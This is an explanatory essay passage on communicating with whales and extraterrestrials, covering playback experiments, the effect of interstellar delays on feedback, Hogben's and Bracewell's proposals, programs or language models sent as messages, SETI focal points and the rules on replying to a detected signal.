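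McCowan concludes that Twain "was actively engaged in a type of vocal coordination" and describes the interaction as intentional, but calls the results preliminary. In a SETI Institute announcement, she went further, calling the interaction the first such exchange between humans and humpbacks "in the humpback 'language'". The announcement also said that Twain responded to each playback and matched the variations in timing. The paper supports a weaker claim, since Twain didn't answer the first two playbacks and matched the timing much less often in the second phase.

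Two participants can match each other's timing without understanding each other. McCowan lists grasshoppers, cicadas and fireflies among the animals that take turns in simple ways, and she compares Twain and the playback system to "coupled" oscillators. Two pendulums on the same beam can also fall into step. The people on the boat were adjusting their timing to Twain's, too. If Twain had called at a steady rate and they had copied it, many of her replies would have matched without any effort on her part. The change between phases suggests that she was doing more than that, but it is hard to be sure from one encounter with one whale.

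The team didn't know exactly what they had said to Twain, because nobody knows exactly what a whup means. They also couldn't tell which whale had made the call they played, and it may have been Twain herself. On several other days they had played 15 archived whups and got no interaction, so perhaps she responded because she recognised the caller. The exchange is reasonable evidence that a whale found the sound worth answering, which is roughly the lowest grade of success, but it is no evidence that either side learned what the other meant.

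### Finding patterns and getting answers

Much of the recent progress with whales and dolphins has come from recordings alone. In 2024 researchers found that sperm whale clicks combine a limited set of rhythms and tempos in many different ways. In February 2025 Inbal Arnon and colleagues reported that humpback song contains recurring pieces whose frequencies follow a pattern typical of words, in which a few are very common and many are rare. Two months later Google announced DolphinGemma, an AI model trained on Herzing's recordings to predict the next sound in a sequence. This work finds structure in the sounds, or helps researchers find it, but doesn't show what any of the sounds refer to. Even the frequency pattern typical of words can occur in meaningless sequences. Methods for translating without a bilingual text might eventually help.

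Researchers can learn more by watching what animals do when they hear a call. The Linguist (2023) mentions prairie dogs, whose behaviour helps researchers interpret their alarm calls. In 2025 Laela Sayigh and colleagues won a prize for work on whistles that many wild dolphins in Florida share. When the researchers played one of these whistles, dolphins tended to move away, so it may be an alarm. The dolphins' response could have contradicted the researchers' guess about what the whistle meant, whereas the team with Twain had no such guess to test.

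Still, a dolphin that swims away has reacted to a sound but hasn't necessarily answered anyone. In an exchange like the one about the dog and the goat, each side can change what it says next based on the last reply. McCowan recommends working towards such exchanges with three linked computers, one to record an animal's calls, one to alter them and one to play them back almost immediately. A team could then vary the sound of a whup as well as its timing, and learn which changes make a whale respond differently.

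## Feedback across interstellar distances

A linguist talking with a dog's owner can be corrected within seconds. Between stars 50 light years apart, a question and its answer each take 50 years to arrive, so one correction takes a century. The 60 or so rounds that Selten and Warglien gave their players would take about 6,000 years.

| Distance | One question and answer | Twenty in a row |
|---|---|---|
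| 4.3 light years (Alpha Centauri) | about 9 years | 172 years |
| 11 light years (Tau Ceti) | 22 years | 440 years |
| 50 light years | 100 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 4,000 years |
| 25,000 light years (the star cluster M13) | 50,000 years | 1 million years |

In *Communications Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, an article from the 1960s, the American cryptologist L. D. Callimahos wrote that the nearest advanced civilisation would probably be at least 100 light years away, even if such civilisations were common. At that distance, a reply would take seven human generations.

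The delay limits how many times a question can depend on an earlier answer, but a sender can put any number of questions in one transmission. If the sender is looking for a limit that could be any of 1,048,576 numbers, halving the possibilities with each question takes 20 rounds, or 2,000 years at 50 light years. If the sender instead asks about 1,023 evenly spaced numbers at once, the answers leave only 1,024 possibilities, and a second batch of 1,023 questions identifies the limit, for a total of 200 years. This requires the sender to be able to read the answers and to think of the questions in advance. The linguist who asked about a goat, for example, couldn't have asked about the word "miri" before learning it from the reply.

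Both civilisations also have to last long enough to exchange messages. In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, Bracewell (1960) estimated that if our galaxy has ten million civilisations more advanced than ours, the nearest is about 100 light years away and they last five million years on average. If there are only a thousand, the nearest is about 2,000 light years away and they last 500 years on average. In the second case, a question and its answer would take about 4,000 years to travel, so a civilisation that lasted 500 years would have been gone for at least 3,500 years when the answer arrived.

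### Hogben's lessons for Mars

Hogben avoided most of this problem by writing for Mars, which radio signals reach in 3 to 22 minutes. He presented his language, Astraglossa, in a 1952 lecture to the British Interplanetary Society. CosmicOS's *Astraglossa* (2014), a page from a later project to design messages, goes through his examples. Hogben represented numbers as rows of pulses and other signs as distinctive groups of signals, which he called flashes.

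1. The sender transmits 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, with one flash for "plus" and another for "equals".
2. To introduce a short sign for six, the sender puts it between two "equals" signs, with 1 + 2 + 3 on one side and six pulses on the other.
3. One flash goes in front of true sums, and a different one goes in front of false sums such as 1 + 3 + 3 = 6.
4. Another flash takes the place of a missing number, as in 1 + ? + 3 = 6.
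5. The sender asks whether 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 or 1 + 3 + 3 = 6, then affirms the first sum and denies the second.

A reader could learn all of this without replying. The false sums are negative examples, which Gold's learners needed, and in the last step the sender answers the question, much as Freudenthal's characters later did. CosmicOS points out one flaw. Hogben first used a flash to mark sums that followed a particular rule and later seemed to use it for true sums in general, and a Martian couldn't have asked him which he meant.

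After arithmetic, Hogben turned to astronomy. Time's *Calling All Martians* reports that he wanted astronomers to calculate when Martians would see particular events in the sky, and to transmit the dates as "interplanetary news items". A Martian who had learned the numbers could match each date with an event visible from Mars, which would provide a first link between the message and the world. Humans could do this because they can calculate what the Martian sky looks like on any date. They know much less about what an observer near another star would notice.

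According to Time, Hogben expected replies to make the teaching easier and improve the teachers' morale, but he could begin without them. He needed them later to teach "we" and "you", which he planned to do by repeating signals that humans had sent alongside signals they had received. Replies also make the question with a missing number more useful, because a reader who sends back two pulses shows that the message arrived and that they understood enough of it to fill the gap.

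Hogben imagined humans and Martians comparing their intelligence by playing "celestial chess". With an opponent 50 light years away, a game in which each player made forty moves would take about 4,000 years.

### A probe that answers from nearby

Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford, doubted that another civilisation would contact us by radio from home. It might have a thousand promising stars within 100 light years, and would be unlikely to keep a thousand powerful transmitters running for years when most of the planets had nobody to listen. He suggested that it would send a probe to each star instead. The probe would orbit the star at a distance where planets have a moderate temperature, draw its power from the star, and carry a large store of information and a computer capable of conversation.

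1. The probe picks up radio signals from the planet and transmits them back.
2. People notice echoes that arrive seconds or minutes late, and repeat them to the probe.
3. The probe tests how sensitive the people's receivers are and what range of frequencies they cover.
4. It then begins its own message, perhaps with a television picture of a constellation.

Even if the probe were on the far side of the Sun, as far from the Sun as the Earth is, a signal would take only about 17 minutes each way. Twenty questions and answers would take about 11 hours.

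An echo is a good opening message because it needs no shared code. The probe sends people's own broadcasts back to them on a frequency that they already use and that evidently gets through their atmosphere. They can notice the delayed copy without understanding anything new, and it shows them that their signal reached something.

An echo alone doesn't show whether a signal reached an intelligence, since natural objects also reflect signals. In 1927 Jørgen Hals, a radio amateur, heard delayed echoes of a Dutch shortwave station, which the physicists Carl Størmer and Balthasar van der Pol then investigated. Bracewell cited their reports as an example of how a probe would sound. Centauri Dreams' *Thinking About Bracewell Probes* (2026) notes that researchers have since proposed various natural causes, but the echoes remain puzzling.

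The Scottish writer Duncan Lunan looked for a message in the old echo records. Time's *Message from a Star* describes how he plotted each echo's delay against its place in the sequence. He saw no pattern until he swapped the axes, when the dots looked to him like the constellation Boötes. Swapping the axes only reflects the graph in a diagonal line, so it left the relations among the dots unchanged. He had also read Bracewell, who had suggested that a probe might begin with a picture of a constellation. According to Centauri Dreams, others have since refuted Lunan's claim.

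Sending the echo back wouldn't show whether it came from a probe or a reflector, because a reflector would return the second signal too. People would have evidence of a probe when it stopped echoing and sent something new. They could try to speed this up by sending one pulse, then two, then three, and waiting to see whether four came back.

An echo also doesn't show what either side means. A probe could play back a weather forecast without understanding it, as McCowan's team did with a whale call. Bracewell thought teaching the probe our language, perhaps with a pictorial dictionary, would "present no problems" after contact. That seems too optimistic, given how much a picture's meaning depends on the viewer. But the probe could try a word and get a correction within the hour, so it would be far better placed than someone reading a message from another star.

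However, the senders would need to build a machine that can learn a language they know nothing about. In effect, they would be sending a learner, like Bob in Juba and Sudan's work, instead of a message. The probe would also be slow. At 300 kilometres a second, a thousandth of the speed of light, it would take 100,000 years to travel 100 light years, and its report would take another century to reach the senders.

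Hardly anyone has looked for such probes. In *Interstellar Probes*, published in 1980, Robert Freitas wrote that essentially no money or observing time had gone into the search, apart from a few modest studies of delayed echoes.

### Sending a program instead of a partner

A program can travel by radio, at the speed of light, and still respond to whoever runs it. Lincos can only describe things to its readers, but Paul Fitzpatrick designed CosmicOS, a message for either aliens or artificial intelligence, around code that the reader can run. It uses four basic symbols (0, 1 and a pair of brackets) to build a programming language and eventually a small simulated world, like those in early text-based computer games.

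*All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (McConnell, 2021) explains how a sender could teach such a language. The sender can use examples to introduce the signs for arithmetic, as in Lincos, and then comparisons, a way to store numbers, and instructions of the form "if this is true, do that". The sender also needs a way to name a series of steps so that later programs can reuse it.

A reader who can run a program sent in the message can experiment with it. Suppose the message introduces a function F with the example F(2) = 4, which fits both doubling and squaring. An ordinary text might not include another example, but a reader with a working program can run F(3) and see whether the result is 6 or 9. Fitzpatrick notes that readers can study the code in detail or treat it as a black box and learn from what it does. They can also try things in the simulated world that the message never mentions.

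Programs can also be compact. McConnell estimates that a simulation of the thousand most important objects in a solar system would need less than 100 kilobytes, including the objects' starting positions and speeds. A reader could run it forward to any date and compare the result with their telescope observations.

But first the reader has to build an interpreter, software that runs the sender's instructions on the reader's computer. The message can't contain the whole interpreter for the same reason that it can't state the whole of its key, and Juba and Sudan's one-way puzzle has the same limitation. Fitzpatrick accepts the assumption that the reader has a computer, since it is hard to imagine anyone detecting the message without good hardware.

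The sender can help the reader check the interpreter by including some inputs with their correct outputs. If the program for calculating sines gives the wrong answer for a right angle, the reader has made a mistake. This is a kind of sensing that works without a reply. But it tests only the calculations, so it wouldn't reveal that the reader had swapped left and right throughout a simulated world.

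A professional programmer who replied to McConnell doubted that anyone could understand alien software, even if its authors wanted them to, because even recent code by colleagues had often been hard to follow. Another commenter answered that people regularly work out what malicious programs do, although the authors tried to prevent it. This suggests that patient readers can achieve a lot, but those readers already have a machine that runs the program. Running an alien program could also be dangerous, and McConnell advises caution about where to run one whose purpose nobody understands.

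In 2024 the astronomer Franck Marchis and the engineer Ignacio López-Francos proposed sending aliens a large language model, an AI system trained on enormous amounts of text. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations*, they suggest that aliens could ask the model about humanity and get answers without waiting for a reply from Earth. They estimate that present technology could send about 100 bits a second to another star. At that rate, Llama-3-70B, a model of around 130 gigabytes, would take more than 300 years to transmit, while a model of a few gigabytes would take less than 20.

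They also suggest compressing the larger model to a few gigabytes without loss of performance. Even eight gigabytes would leave less than one bit for each of its 70 billion adjustable numbers, so starting with a smaller model would probably be better.

The proposal assumes that the aliens have already learned one of our languages. If they hadn't, they could collect as much text from the model as they liked and look for patterns in it, but they couldn't point at an object and ask what it is called. A model that also produced images, which Marchis and López-Francos consider possible, would be more helpful. Aliens who understood pictures could type in a word and see what appeared, although the model's answers might be wrong.

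Another option is to put a rugged computer with a language model on every space mission. Whoever found it wouldn't need to build an interpreter, because the model would come with the machine that runs it, just as a DNA molecule, unlike a list of its letters, comes with its chemistry. However, a spacecraft as fast as Voyager 1 would take about 75,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri.

None of these programs gives the sender any feedback. If every reader gets stuck on the brackets, the sender never finds out and can't transmit a clearer lesson. A program can take the sender's place in a conversation, but only as well as the sender could prepare it in advance.

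### Meeting without an appointment

A receiver will miss a program that arrives while its telescope is pointing elsewhere. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a similar problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which two people who can't talk to each other have to meet in New York without having agreed on a time or place. Each can choose what they expect the other to choose, such as noon at a famous landmark. Schelling called such choices focal points.

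Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, notes that Schelling applied the idea to radio signals from space. Schelling cited the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison, who in 1959 had proposed listening at hydrogen's 21-centimetre wavelength. Hydrogen is the most common element, so astronomers on any planet might think of that wavelength.

Players tried the New York game on American television in 2006 and found each other within hours, at the Empire State Building and in Times Square. *When Should We Listen for Alien Signals?* (Cowing, 2026) uses Grand Central Terminal as its example of an obvious place. Even people who know the same city can disagree about its most obvious meeting place, and Wright observes that there is very little we can be sure we share with aliens.

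Wright's own proposal, which derives a frequency from Max Planck's natural units, illustrates the difficulty. When Planck introduced these units in 1900, he wrote that they would keep their meaning even for "extraterrestrial and non-human cultures". The frequency they give is far too high to use, so Wright divides it repeatedly by about 137, a number that comes from the strength of electromagnetism. Fifteen divisions give 26 gigahertz and sixteen give 191 megahertz, both of which radio telescopes can receive.

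Physicists can define Planck's units with either of two versions of his constant, which differ by a factor of 2π. The choice changes the Planck length by a factor of about 2.5 and would also change Wright's frequencies. Wright concedes that many of his choices are arbitrary. Other writers prefer different frequencies, and *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* mentions the one with a wavelength of 21 centimetres divided by π. If five frequencies seem equally natural and each side picks one at random, their choices will match only one time in five. A sender can use all five, but has to divide its power between them.

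Guessing the right frequency matters less than it did, because some receivers can now search billions of frequencies at once. A receiver must still point in the right direction at the right time, which is especially hard if the sender saves energy by aiming a narrow beam at each planet only occasionally.

Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, are testing one possible solution at the SETI Institute. Observers in a narrow band of the sky could see the Earth pass in front of the Sun once a year. This would show them that the Earth exists and orbits at a distance where liquid water is possible. The middle of the passage is an obvious moment to send a signal. Seen from Earth, the sender would then be exactly opposite the Sun, so astronomers know where to point their telescopes each night.

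The sender has to allow for light's travel time. Suppose someone 50.25 light years away transmits on seeing the Earth cross the Sun. The light they see is already 50.25 years old, and their signal takes another 50.25 years to reach us. It arrives 100.5 years after the crossing, when the Earth is on the opposite side of the Sun. For the signal to arrive at the right moment, they would have to know the distance very precisely and wait half a year before transmitting. Sheikh and colleagues leave this correction to the sender, who would probably have fewer stars to deal with and may have better instruments.

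*A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (2026) estimates that two earlier surveys of the radio sky had spent only about 0.0004% of their time, by accident, looking at the anti-solar point, the spot in the sky directly opposite the Sun. A trial on three nights in 2023 with the Allen Telescope Array in California found no signals from beyond the Earth. The full survey should be able to detect a transmitter as powerful as Arecibo's up to 32 to 79 light years away, depending on the signal. By October 2026 it had covered only about 12% of the planned positions, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of signals.

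Focal points help the two sides meet, but not interpret each other. Two strangers who both go to Grand Central at noon may still share no language. Encoding is a partial exception, because an obvious format can reveal a message's structure. The length of the Arecibo message does this, as does the length (31 × 41 = 1,271 digits) of a practice message that Bernard Oliver composed after the Green Bank conference.

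The reader then has to interpret the picture without such help. Oliver's picture shows a fish and a wavy line running from the third planet. Callimahos took the line to mean that the planet is covered with water, and the fish to mean that the senders, who live on the fourth planet, must have visited it. A reader who found the right rectangle could just as easily take the fish for a god or a constellation.

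### Who may send the first reply

If astronomers find a signal, feedback can begin only when somebody answers it. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), researchers should cooperate with international consultations, through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, on whether to reply and what to say. Until the outcome of those consultations is known, "no reply should be sent".

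The principle dates from the original declaration of 1989, according to a press release about the update (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026). In 1995, the Academy's SETI committee also drafted separate protocols on replying (Astrobiology, *SETI Post Detection Protocols Progress Towards a New Version*, 2025). The 2026 declaration still leaves the procedure for the consultations to a future agreement. It offers guidance to people who search for signals and contains no penalties for ignoring it.

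Hogben had similar misgivings in 1952. He thought that humans, given their record of slavery and colonisation, might well dread the consequences of revealing themselves to more intelligent beings.

If a signal came from 50 light years away, sending a reply and receiving an answer would take a century, so ten years of consultation would make the first exchange only a tenth longer. Some of that time would be well spent on the content, because a reply that contained only a greeting wouldn't test anything. A good reply could include many questions at once, like Hogben's sums with a missing number, so that the answers would show which parts of the message humans had understood.

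With a probe in the solar system, by contrast, the consultations would take far longer than the exchange. It is also unclear whether the rule against replying would apply, because it takes effect only once a detection is confirmed, and people might be unable to confirm that an echo came from a probe without sending something back. The International Academy of Astronautics expressly leaves messages sent before that point outside the declaration.
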